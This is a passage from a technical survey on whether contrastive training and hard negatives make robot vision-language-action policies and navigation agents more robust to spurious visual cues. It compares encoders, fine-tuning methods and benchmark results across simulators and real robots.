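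Models that scored better on questions about images also did better in Calvin, but there was no clear relationship in the other two simulators. The smallest model, Kosmos-2, came last in Calvin, completing an average of 3.1 of the five tasks. But it came first in SimplerEnv with 60.4% and was less than a point behind the best model in LIBERO.

The experiment most like hard-negative fine-tuning gave Qwen2.5-VL extra training on skills that ought to help a robot, such as pointing to a location, judging distances and answering questions about robot videos. Scores rose by about 20% on pointing and by 60% on questions about robot recordings. But in Calvin, the policies built on these models did slightly worse than the policy built on the original model, or at best about the same. The model with the smallest drop in policy performance had trained on a mixture that included a lot of general data.

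None of these skills involved rejecting a background cue, so hard-negative fine-tuning might still work better. But the result shows that a backbone can improve on a closely related test without making the robot perform any better.

Freezing the image encoder during robot training had a much larger effect. Calvin scores are the average number of tasks completed out of five, and SimplerEnv scores are success rates.

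| Backbone | Calvin, all trained | Calvin, encoder frozen | SimplerEnv, all trained | SimplerEnv, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3% | 13.3% |

If a more robust encoder is transferred to a robot, freezing it would protect whatever it learned from hard negatives, but the policy would perform badly. Training the encoder on the robot data makes the policy much better, but also exposes the encoder to the correlations in that data.

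One kind of extra training did help. *VLM4VLA* trained Qwen3-VL to predict robot movements as text-like tokens from real camera images, then built a policy on the resulting model. The table shows success rates in SimplerEnv.

| Extra training before the policy | Encoder frozen in policy training | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| Movement prediction, language model only | 28.0% | 56.3% |
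| Movement prediction, language model and image encoder | 45.7% | 59.4% |

The gain from 27.6% to 45.7% with the image encoder frozen shows that the original encoder lacked information the robot needed. However, the extra training used the same collection of demonstrations as the policy, so it partly replaced the robot training that the encoder missed by being frozen. When the encoder was also updated during policy training, the gain was only 3.1 points, or three of the 96 trials run for each policy.

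These experiments measure whether the robot completes its task, not whether it follows a shortcut, so they are better evidence of a backbone's general usefulness than of its robustness to spurious cues.

### What makes an image encoder useful to a robot?

An earlier study gave more reason for optimism. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 frozen image encoders on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave or hammering a nail. They trained a small policy on each encoder, then changed the lighting or textures, or added unrelated objects.

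Encoders designed for robots did no better under these changes than ordinary ones, and the best robot encoder ranked seventh. Among Vision Transformers, the best predictor of success was how closely the encoder's attention matched the outlines of objects, even though nobody had trained it to find them. Burns and colleagues measured this match with the Jaccard index, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Neither accuracy on ImageNet nor a preference for shape over texture predicted success.

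Two of the encoders were also tested on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver in a new position and under different lighting. The encoder that was better at separating objects succeeded in four of ten trials, and the other, which was designed for robots, never succeeded.

This fits the idea that a policy is more robust if its encoder distinguishes objects from their background. It would also be a reason to use methods like Ranasinghe and colleagues' change to CLIP's summary vector, which improved both object outlines and robustness on Waterbirds. But the 15 encoders differed in many other ways, and Burns and colleagues didn't improve one encoder's attention and then retest the policy.

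Later comparisons found better predictors of policy success. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) used linear layers to predict the state of a simulated scene from the features of nine visual models, including CLIP. The state included the position, shape and material of each object, the lighting and the angles of the robot's joints. In three simulators, the accuracy of these predictions was a better guide to policy success than segmentation was.

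An encoder gets a higher score of this kind if it keeps information about lighting, which could be a spurious feature in a particular set of demonstrations. An encoder that discarded every possible spurious cue might therefore be worse for a robot. This agrees with the scrubbing experiments, in which the policies became robust while their visual vectors still contained the cue.

### CLIP and SigLIP as robot encoders

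*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) compared 20 encoders, using the same action network for all of them. It tested a simulated humanoid on kitchen tasks in RoboCasa and a two-armed robot in RoboTwin. The table shows the success rates of some of the policies with frozen encoders.

| Encoder | Main training | RoboCasa | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images and captions | 11.4% | 21.3% |
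| SigLIP | Images and captions | 13.7% | 28.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and captions | 29.1% | 44.2% |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 32.3% | 49.4% |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 31.2% | 30.4% |
| VGGT-Ω | Three-dimensional geometry | 35.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | Generative vision-language model | 19.6% | 51.4% |

CLIP came last in RoboCasa and eighteenth in RoboTwin. DINOv2 also beat CLIP on three tasks with a real robot. SigLIP 2, which is also trained on captions, did about as well as some of the best encoders trained without them, so captions don't necessarily explain CLIP's poor results.

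Agarwal and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 made background-driven errors about as often as SigLIP when both used 16-pixel patches. Yet in RoboCasa, SigLIP 2's success rate was more than double SigLIP's. The two studies used different image resolutions, but the comparison suggests that an encoder can become much better for robots without making fewer of these errors.

Segmentation scores didn't predict success here. DINOv3 is better than DINOv2 at segmentation, by 1.7 to 6.4 points depending on model size, but its policies succeeded less often, by 19 to 22 points in RoboTwin. This doesn't necessarily contradict Burns and colleagues, who measured attention without training the encoder to segment anything and tested robots under new conditions. Liang and colleagues used published segmentation scores and mostly compared policies under their training conditions.

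They also tested replacing the vectors for individual patches with an average for each camera view, and DINOv2's success rate in RoboCasa fell from 32.3% to 9.9%. A robot policy needs information about where things are, and the average loses most of it. CLIP's usual loss trains only the summary embedding of the whole image. Contrastive fine-tuning with hard negatives could therefore improve that embedding on Waterbirds without similarly improving the patch vectors that a robot uses.

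The best predictor of success that Liang and colleagues found was how well a small network could infer the robot's movement from an encoder's features for two camera images. In RoboTwin, the network's error had a rank correlation of −0.75 with success. The error predicted success less well in RoboCasa, and it didn't predict which encoders would benefit most from further training.

### Limits of comparing encoders by task success

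Standard benchmarks may not show whether a better encoder helps a robot follow instructions. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy with only 49 million parameters and no vision-language model. The policy scored 97.0% on LIBERO, about the same as π0.5. In RoboTwin, removing the instructions raised its success rate from 75.8% to 78.5%, because each scene already identified the task.

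An encoder that makes scenes easier to recognize could therefore raise the policy's RoboTwin score while making the policy rely less on the instruction. A crossed test would reveal this, but Chen and colleagues tested their policy only under conditions similar to those in training.

They also confirmed that a good encoder needs to adapt to the robot. Freezing their policy's DINOv2 encoder lowered the average success rate on LIBERO from 97.0% to 77.2%. Training everything from random weights did slightly better, at 78.1%.

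The training objective can matter as much as the encoder. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, trained policies to predict features of a future camera image as well as the next movements. On LIBERO-Plus, the policy built on Qwen3.5 scored 81.1%, the one built on the image generator Ovis-U1 80.0% and the one built on DINOv2 70.4%. But the Ovis-U1 policy scored only 65.3% when it was trained to generate the future image instead of predicting its features. That 15-point drop is larger than the 11-point gap between the best and worst backbones. Yu and colleagues caution that the three policies also differ in architecture, so the scores don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

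### How robot training erodes the backbone

Even if hard negatives improved a backbone in a way that mattered for robots, later training could overwrite the improvement. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model on robot demonstrations and tested it along the way on GQA, a set of questions about objects, their properties and their positions in photographs. The model lost 94% of its original GQA accuracy within 10,000 training steps.

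Their method, Anchor-Align, adds two losses to the usual one for imitating movements. The first keeps the backbone close to a frozen copy of itself. If $H_u$ contains the vectors for the image and the instruction at layer $u$, and $H_u^{(0)}$ contains those of the frozen copy, the anchoring loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{u=1}^{L}\frac{1}{Nd}\lVert H_u-H_u^{(0)}\rVert_F^2$$

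where $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of vectors in each layer and $d$ is their length. This is the average squared difference between the two sets of numbers. The backbone can still change to help predict movements, but it pays a penalty for doing so.

The second loss connects words with movements. For each group of movements in the demonstrations, a program labels the main direction with one of six words, such as "left" or "up". The backbone learns to predict this word from the same image and instruction that the policy uses to predict the movement.

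The table shows average success rates on LIBERO-Pro, here with reworded instructions, different objects or swapped positions, and on LIBERO-Plus.

| Training | LIBERO-Pro | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Movement loss only | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| With direction words | 65.9% | 88.6% |
| With anchoring | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| With both (Anchor-Align) | 71.9% | 90.3% |

Each loss helped on its own, and anchoring helped more on LIBERO-Pro. When Dalal and colleagues mixed up the direction words, so that "forward" might stand for a movement to the right, LIBERO-Pro success fell to 61.4% even with anchoring, so the wrong words apparently cancelled most of its benefit. Most of Anchor-Align's improvement on LIBERO-Pro came from trials with swapped positions, where success rose from 2.3% to only 22.6%.

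Keeping more of the backbone's original knowledge doesn't always make a better policy. The frozen backbone kept all of its accuracy on GQA but produced the worst policy, while Anchor-Align kept about 65% and produced the best. A good policy seems to need a backbone that retains its original knowledge but can still be adapted.

In a test on a real robot arm, Dalal and colleagues trained a policy to put a green mug on a plate and then asked it to use a pink mug instead. After ordinary training, it still picked up the green mug in 90% of trials. With Anchor-Align, it picked up the pink mug every time but placed it on the plate in only 40% of trials.

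Dalal and colleagues interpret the first result as a sign that training had erased the backbone's understanding of colour. Another explanation is that the policy still represented the colours but had not learned to use them, since every demonstration of this task involved the green mug. The drop on GQA supports their view, but a score on written answers can also fall because the model has lost the ability to produce them. Testing whether a linear classifier could still tell the mugs apart using the policy's visual vectors would help to separate these explanations.

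Anchoring would be a natural addition to the direct test of hard negatives, because it could preserve the backbone's added robustness during robot training. But it would also preserve any shortcuts that remained in the frozen copy. Dalal and colleagues anchored only ordinary backbones, so their results don't show which effect would be larger.

### Other ways to protect the backbone

Several groups have tried to limit the damage by changing how the backbone learns from robot data. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (Grover, Gopalkrishnan et al., 2025) combines a frozen image encoder with a trainable one and represents movements as text. Versions of OpenVLA and π0 trained this way were more robust to changed backgrounds and reworded instructions.

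A stricter approach, knowledge insulation, stops the action expert's training signal from reaching the backbone. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) only weakens the signal, so the backbone can still adapt a little. Insulation does not guarantee robustness. When Dalal and colleagues combined it with extra training on images and text, their policy scored 48.5% on LIBERO-Pro, compared with 61.0% from ordinary training.

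The backbone may need less protection from the action expert's training signal if the action expert is trained first. *APT* trains the action expert to predict movements from images alone, then trains the policy with instructions. After this first stage, training the backbone jointly with the action expert gave higher success on most of the LIBERO-Pro suites than shielding the backbone from the action expert's training signal. An untrained action expert may at first send the backbone a poor training signal, which destroys more of what the backbone has learned than a pretrained expert's signal would. If so, whether a robot benefits from a more robust backbone could depend on the order in which its parts are trained.

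## Do contrastive losses and hard negatives help when applied to embodied agents directly?

Hard negatives have raised navigation agents' success rates at following instructions in unfamiliar buildings, but by only one to four percentage points. Robot policies have gained more from training that supplies a correct action for each of several instructions in the same scene, or that links a new kind of instruction to a skill the policy already has. Few of these experiments test whether an agent has stopped relying on a spurious cue.

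### Hard negatives in navigation

In vision-language navigation, an agent in a simulated building follows an instruction such as "Walk up the stairs and wait at the top." The standard test, Room-to-Room (R2R), uses photographs of 90 homes. At each step, the agent sees a panorama and chooses which neighbouring position to move to. It trains in 61 of the homes and is tested in the other 29, which it has not seen before.

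Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, added three contrastive losses to this training:

- **Routes.** Two routes match if they have the same start and destination and neither is much longer than the shortest route (at most 1.2 times as many steps). The hard negatives also have the same start and destination, but take at least 1.4 times as many steps.
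- **Instructions.** An instruction matches its own rewordings, which come from synonyms or from translating it into another language and back. The hard negatives contain the same parts in the wrong order or repeat some of them.
- **Parts of an instruction.** Neighbouring parts match, and parts further apart are negatives.

Each loss also uses routes or instructions from other examples as ordinary negatives. A hard-negative route has the same start and destination as the correct route, so the agent can't use them to reject it. The rewordings serve as hard positives.

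Many negatives are still too easy, and some are false. To filter them, the program compares each negative $n$ with the anchor $q$ and with the matches $p_i$. It keeps the negative only if

$$\min_i s(q,p_i)-m \;<\; s(q,n) \;<\; 1-m$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $m=0.25$. A negative with a similarity above 0.75 probably fits after all, so the program discards it. It also discards any negative that is more than 0.25 less similar than the least similar match. A similar rule keeps only the harder matches.

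The table shows results in unfamiliar homes. SPL is the success rate weighted by path length, so a success counts for less if the agent took a longer route than necessary. R4R joins R2R routes into longer ones, and RxR is a larger dataset with longer instructions.

| Agent and dataset | Success, before | Success, after | SPL, before | SPL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop, R2R | 51% | 54% | 47% | 50% |
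| RecBERT (OSCAR), R2R | 57% | 61% | 53% | 55% |
| RecBERT (PREVALENT), R2R | 63% | 64% | 57% | 59% |
| RecBERT (PREVALENT), R4R | 41.2% | 44.4% | 31.7% | 35.1% |
| RecBERT (PREVALENT), RxR | 44.9% | 47.2% | 39.3% | 40.7% |

The R2R rows show results for the 18 test homes. In the 11 validation homes, which were also unfamiliar, success rose by at most one point.

Liang and colleagues also tested the route loss alone, on a smaller training set. SPL was 52.90% without the loss, 53.14% with the loss and unfiltered negatives, and 55.47% once the filter was added. The filter therefore accounts for almost all of the gain. But it removes false negatives and selects harder matches as well as selecting harder negatives, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hard negatives.

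With all three losses, the agent's success rate rose from 57.2% to 62.1%, while its average path grew from 11.0 to 12.4 metres. The agent therefore did not simply learn to avoid detours, even though the hard-negative routes were detours.

### Replacing views along the correct route

A hard negative can also be a copy of the correct route with one or two views changed. Song, Gianni and colleagues (2024) used such routes in *Fine-Grained Alignment in Vision-and-Language Navigation through Bayesian Optimization* to train a model that chooses among complete candidate routes instead of moving step by step. Earlier models of this kind were trained on shuffled routes and routes that did not follow the instruction, both of which look very different from the correct route.

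Choosing which views to replace is difficult, so the program uses Bayesian optimization, which bases each new guess on the results of earlier ones. For each proposed set of replacements, a copy of the navigation model scores the altered route against the original instruction. The program keeps the routes that raise the copy's loss most, and the main model trains on them as negatives. The copy gets the main model's new weights only occasionally, which keeps the search stable.

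In unfamiliar R2R homes, the method raised success from 66.7% to 67.7% and SPL from 62% to 64%. The 1.48% gain in success reported in the paper is relative. Song and colleagues also built a step-by-step agent on the new encoder. It succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 59% for an agent built on an earlier encoder, Airbert. But the two encoders were pre-trained differently, so the negatives may not explain the difference.

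The choice of negatives mattered more in a comparison on a smaller training set.

| Added negatives | Source of the new views | Rounds of search | Success in unfamiliar homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 51.4% |
| Two, replacing random views | Another room | None | 50.1% |
| One | Same room | 3 | 51.0% |
| One | Another room | 3 | 52.4% |
| Two | Another room | 3 | 53.1% |
| Two | Another room | 5 | 56.5% |

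Replacing random views did slightly worse than adding no negatives, so the search was necessary. Views from the same room didn't help, although they should have made the hardest negatives. Song and colleagues suggest that routes with these views were too similar to the correct one to be informative. Some may also have been false negatives, since a different view of the kitchen can still fit "walk through the kitchen".

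If a route is altered by inserting a view from another room, a model could reject it without reading the instruction, because a real route can't jump from the kitchen to a bedroom for one step and then return. Caption models similarly learned to recognize clumsy edits. The paper doesn't test whether a model can spot the altered routes without the instruction, which would show how much this matters.

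Both navigation methods did better in unfamiliar homes, which is evidence of better generalization. Neither experiment identified a misleading cue and reversed it, so the agents could still be relying on shortcuts that work in most homes.

### Contrastive fine-tuning for robot arms

Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning can hurt performance on robot-arm tasks. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applied CLIP's loss to videos of robots doing household tasks. The loss matches the last frame of each video with a description of the task, such as an image of an open cupboard with "open the cupboard". It ignores the earlier frames, which a policy needs to understand to decide how to move.

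When they fine-tuned their own model this way, the last frame and the description had almost the same embedding. But the similarity between the earlier frames and the description became erratic, which made it a poor measure of task progress. Fine-tuning CLIP with this loss also lowered the success rate of policies built on it in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen.

Ma and colleagues trained LIV by starting from CLIP's weights and using 90,000 short videos of people working in kitchens. They kept CLIP's loss and added another, which trains the model so that each frame's similarity to the last frame rises as the video progresses. The negatives are the last frames of other videos, chosen at random.

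The similarity between an image and the instruction also served as a reward, and a planning program searched for movements that would increase it. The table shows success rates in FrankaKitchen and in MetaWorld, a simulated tabletop.

| Model | FrankaKitchen | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with CLIP's loss | 3.2% | 30.7% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2% | 45.3% |
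| LIV, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 20.0% | 55.2% |

CLIP's loss helped a little with planning, even though it harmed the policies in FrankaKitchen. Planning needs a model that recognizes when the task is done, and matching the last frame trains the model to do this. A policy also needs useful features at every earlier step.

A policy built on LIV did better than one built on CLIP at controlling a real robot arm that put one of three fruits into one of three containers. The image did not indicate which fruit or container was correct, so there was no visual shortcut for LIV to remove.

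### Matching observations by the robot's pose

In *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a contrastive loss to match observations in which the robot's arm is in a similar position, rather than to match images with text.

When the GR00T N1.5 policy was tested on demonstrations of the same task in different simulated kitchens, its backbone's features depended almost entirely on what the kitchen looked like. A simple classifier could use these features to identify the kitchen's layout 99.6% of the time. It could identify which of 32 stages the task had reached only 1.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

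Their loss, RS-CL (Robot State-aware Contrastive Loss), applies to a batch of $B$ observations. The program makes a second version of each observation by masking the features from one camera. If $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the embedding of observation $i$, $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_j$ is the embedding of the masked version of observation $j$, and $\mathbf{q}_i$ describes the position of the robot's hand and gripper, the loss is

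$$-\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\log\frac{e^{s(\mathbf{z}_i,\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(\mathbf{z}_i,\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_k)/\tau}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{-\lVert \mathbf{q}_i-\mathbf{q}_j\rVert/\beta}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert \mathbf{q}_i-\mathbf{q}_k\rVert/\beta}}$$

Every item in the batch is partly a match, unlike in the ordinary InfoNCE loss, with a weight $w_{ij}$ that depends on how close its pose is to the anchor's. If a batch contains the anchor itself, an observation at a distance of 0.1 and another at a distance of 2, their weights with $\beta=1$ are 49%, 44% and 7%.

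RS-CL doesn't mine hard negatives. Observations with the same pose in two different kitchens act more like hard positives, and pulling them together should reduce the influence of the kitchen's appearance. But the weights in the loss don't depend on the instruction, so if the arm starts every task from the same pose, the loss also pulls together observations that call for different movements. The policy trains at the same time on the usual movement-prediction loss, which has to keep those observations apart.

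In RoboCasa, RS-CL raised success from 65.7% to 69.7%. An ordinary InfoNCE loss in the same setup reached 67.3%, so weighting by pose accounts for more than half of the gain. Without the camera masking, success fell to 65.3%. On a real arm, RS-CL raised average success from 45.0% to 58.3%.

In tests separate from those above, Kim and colleagues deliberately changed the visual conditions for the real arm, using new object colours, table coverings and containers, and darker lighting. RS-CL helped there too, and also when they put two familiar objects side by side and named one of them. None of the tests reversed a cue that had been paired with a particular task in training.

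A classifier given features from the policy trained with RS-CL could identify the stage of the task 22.9% of the time. Training on movements alone had already raised this accuracy to 20.3%, so RS-CL added little. The classifier could also still identify the kitchen's layout 93.6% of the time. As with task scrubbing, a policy can improve while its features still contain the information that a shortcut would use.

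### Several instructions for the same image

To stop a policy from inferring its task from the scene, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, add more instructions to existing recordings, along with the actions that would carry them out. For a wheeled robot, the method works as follows:

1. A program divides each recorded drive into simple movements, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. At the points where one movement ends and another begins, a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) looks at the image and proposes something else the robot could have done. It writes an instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", and names the simple movement that would begin it.
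3. A small policy, trained only to follow simple commands, generates the corresponding actions for that image.
4. A VLA based on PaliGemma trains on the original and the new examples.

Glossop and colleagues justify this with a bound on how much the instruction helps to predict the action:

$$I(a;\ell\mid o)\;\geq\;H(c\mid o)-H(c\mid \ell,o)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $\ell$ the instruction, $o$ the image and $c$ the simple command. The left side is the quantity that *APT* showed to be small when the image identifies the task. If four commands are equally common for an image and each instruction clearly implies one of them, the right side is 2 bits. The bound applies to the training data, and the authors assume that a policy trained on such data will follow instructions better.

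The test covered 27 instructions in office hallways, a kitchen and a park, with five trials of each. The new examples raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The ordinary policy drove well, but the instructions had little effect on its driving. It often succeeded when avoiding obstacles was enough, as in "move between the rows of chairs".

People judged only about 70% of the new instructions correct, and some of the generated actions would probably have led to a collision. The method also creates no new images, so the training data never shows what happens after the robot leaves its recorded route. This might be one reason success fell from 63% to about 40% when a person walked in front of the robot.

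For a robot arm, success also doubled when the scene contained other objects that the robot could have picked up or used. Without such objects, the two policies did about equally well. This helps rule out the explanation that the extra examples simply improved the policy's control of the arm. However, there was no comparison with the same number of extra examples that didn't offer alternatives, so some of the navigation gain could come from more varied instructions.

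### How does this differ from a hard negative?

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a door on the left and tables on the right. In the recording, it turns right to follow the instruction "go along the tables". Pairing the same right turn with the instruction "go to the door" would create a hard negative, because only the instruction differs from the recording. A contrastive loss would lower the score of this pair. But it wouldn't specify the correct action, so the policy could reduce the loss by stopping or by driving into a wall.

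CAST pairs "go to the door" with a left turn. Training on this example raises the probability of the left turn, which lowers the probability of every other action, including the right turn. The example therefore discourages the mismatched right turn as a hard negative would, and it also shows the model the correct action.

CAST also avoids a shortcut that hard-negative captions can teach, which is to reject anything that looks edited. It pairs every new instruction with an action to imitate, so recognizing that a machine wrote the instruction doesn't help the model predict the action.

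### Teaching a policy what "not" means

Robot policies have the same trouble with negation as CLIP. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with instructions such as "pick up one fruit but not apple". π0.5 succeeded in 92.77% of trials with ordinary instructions and 2.60% with negated ones.

Their method, NegaAlign, corrects this without any demonstrations of negated instructions. It starts from a policy that can already pick up each fruit and uses three instructions for the same image:

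- the negated instruction $\ell^n$, such as "pick up one fruit but not apple"
- an allowed instruction $\ell^a$, such as "pick up the orange"
- the excluded instruction $\ell^e$, "pick up the apple"

Li and colleagues freeze the whole policy and insert small new layers into the backbone. These layers adjust the representation of the instruction, and a gate switches them off if it contains no negation. For an image patch $i$, let $D_i$ be the distance between the patch's features under two different instructions. The main loss is

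$$\sum_{i\in\Psi} w_i\,D_i(\ell^n,\ell^a),\qquad w_i\propto D_i(\ell^a,\ell^e)$$

where $\Psi$ contains the patches whose features differ most between the allowed and the excluded instruction. These are usually the patches that show the fruit. The loss trains the new layers to make the image features for "not apple" the same as the original policy's features for "orange".

NegaAlign uses the excluded instruction only to find the relevant patches. Its loss pulls the features towards the allowed instruction but does not push them away from the excluded one. The excluded instruction would make a good hard negative, since it shares the scene with the allowed one and differs only in the object.

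The next table shows success rates on negated instructions in simulation. For comparison, the last column gives the rates for policies trained on demonstrations of negated instructions.

| Policy | Ordinary training | NegaAlign | Negated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 1.05% | 57.75% | 68.85% |
| π0 | 15.40% | 63.30% | 71.25% |
| π0.5 | 2.60% | 88.45% | 88.60% |

For π0.5, NegaAlign trained 11.6 million parameters in under five hours, while training on the demonstrations took 180 hours. π0.5's success rate on ordinary instructions hardly changed. On a real robot arm, its success rate with negated instructions rose from 12.4% to 88.8% over 250 trials.

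### How training on language reached the robot's actions

NegaAlign never runs the action expert during training. The improvement must therefore reach the robot's movements through the backbone's features.

Li and colleagues blocked parts of the network's attention to trace how the instruction affected the movements. When they stopped the action expert from attending directly to the words in the backbone's deeper layers, it still distinguished the allowed instruction from the excluded one. When they stopped the image features from attending to the words, it barely distinguished them. The instruction therefore affected the movements mainly by changing how the backbone represented the image.

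This is why adjusting the words alone wasn't enough. Without the loss on the image patches, success with negated instructions was 21.35%. Replacing the gated layers with ungated ones kept success with negated instructions at 86.65% but cut success with ordinary instructions to 40.52%, because the policy then altered those instructions too.

The result shows that training on images and instructions can change what a robot does. Most of the extra backbone training in *VLM4VLA* didn't improve the robot's behavior, but NegaAlign's task was easier. The policy already had every skill it needed, and the training target was features that already produced the right movement.

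The policy from *APT*, which protects the backbone during robot training, followed only 8.20% of the negated instructions, so this protection isn't enough by itself. Having a separate vision-language model rewrite each instruction in positive terms worked better, but π0.5 reached only 55.70% with it. The rewriting model sometimes dropped the exclusion, turning "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate".

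The test is narrow, though. Li and colleagues wrote 13 sets of instructions by hand for the simulated tasks and five for the real arm, and said they aimed to adapt a policy to a specific list of negated instructions. In most sets, the negation left only one allowed action. A policy could therefore do well by learning that "not the apple" means "the orange" in a given scene, without learning exclusion in general. A harder test would use new objects, or several allowed objects that the policy had never seen together.

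### Contrast at inference time

Some methods leave the policy's weights unchanged and compare two of its predictions while the robot is running. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares the policy's predictions from the real camera image and from a copy with the relevant objects removed. An object detector finds the objects named in the instruction, a second program tracks them from frame to frame, and a third fills in the background.

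If $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the probability of action $a$ given the real image and $\pi(a\mid\hat o)$ is its probability given the altered one, the robot samples its action from

$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid \hat o)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=0$, the method is the ordinary policy. Suppose the policy gives the right action a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%, and removing the object changes these to 20% and 80%. The wrong action depends mostly on the surroundings, since it becomes more likely without the object. At $\alpha=1$, the method raises the right action from 40% to 64% and lowers the wrong one from 60% to 36%.

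The altered image could serve as a hard negative for removing a shortcut, because it shares the real image's background and lacks the object. But the policy never trains on it, so the shortcut remains in the weights and the robot has to make the comparison at every step.

In simulation, average success over nine tasks rose from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for an older policy called Octo, and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. Some tasks got worse. For example, Octo's success rate at closing a drawer fell from 31% to 21%. On a real arm, π0's average success over six tasks slightly more than doubled, but tasks took 24% longer.

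Wu and colleagues also changed the brightness, the table's texture, the layout and the surrounding objects. Changing the brightness cut the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 by 48% and 75% in relative terms, and the method made the drop smaller in every condition. The tests don't show whether such drops come from shortcuts or from unfamiliar images. Some of the improvement may come from the object detector, which gives the robot another estimate of where the named object is.

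Policy Contrastive Decoding compares a policy's predictions with and without the object, so it can't help if removing the object doesn't change the prediction. Counterfactual Action Guidance makes the same kind of comparison but removes the instruction instead. DeLock also uses contrast at inference time.

DILL (Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead) makes a policy less sensitive to its surroundings by shaping its predictive features rather than through a contrastive comparison. It scored 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT and well below π0.5. These policies have different backbones and training data, so the scores don't show which training method is better.

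### Which experiments tested a broken correlation?

A direct test would train an agent with hard negatives and then run crossed trials on a real robot. The table shows which of these conditions each experiment met.

| Method | Hard negatives in training? | Broken correlation in the test? | Real robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive losses for routes and instructions | Yes | No, only unfamiliar homes | No |
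| Replacing views along a route | Yes | No, only unfamiliar homes | No |
| LIV | No | No | Yes |
| RS-CL | No | No, only changed appearance | Yes |
| CAST | No, alternatives with correct actions | Partly | Yes |
| NegaAlign | Only to select image patches | Partly | Yes |
| Policy Contrastive Decoding | No, contrast only at inference time | No, only changed scenes | Yes |

CAST partly meets the second condition because its manipulation tests added objects that made several tasks plausible, so the policy could no longer infer the task from the image. But CAST didn't pair a familiar cue with the opposite instruction or measure a shortcut rate. NegaAlign broke a correlation in the language, because instructions in the original training had named only objects the robot should handle. But its adaptation trained the policy on negated instructions, so the final test wasn't out of distribution in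 that respect.

The two methods that trained on hard negatives ran only in simulated homes, and neither was tested with a reversed cue. The closest experiment to such a test is the task-scrubbing one with the coloured cups and the blue towel, which used crossed cues on a real robot but no contrastive loss.
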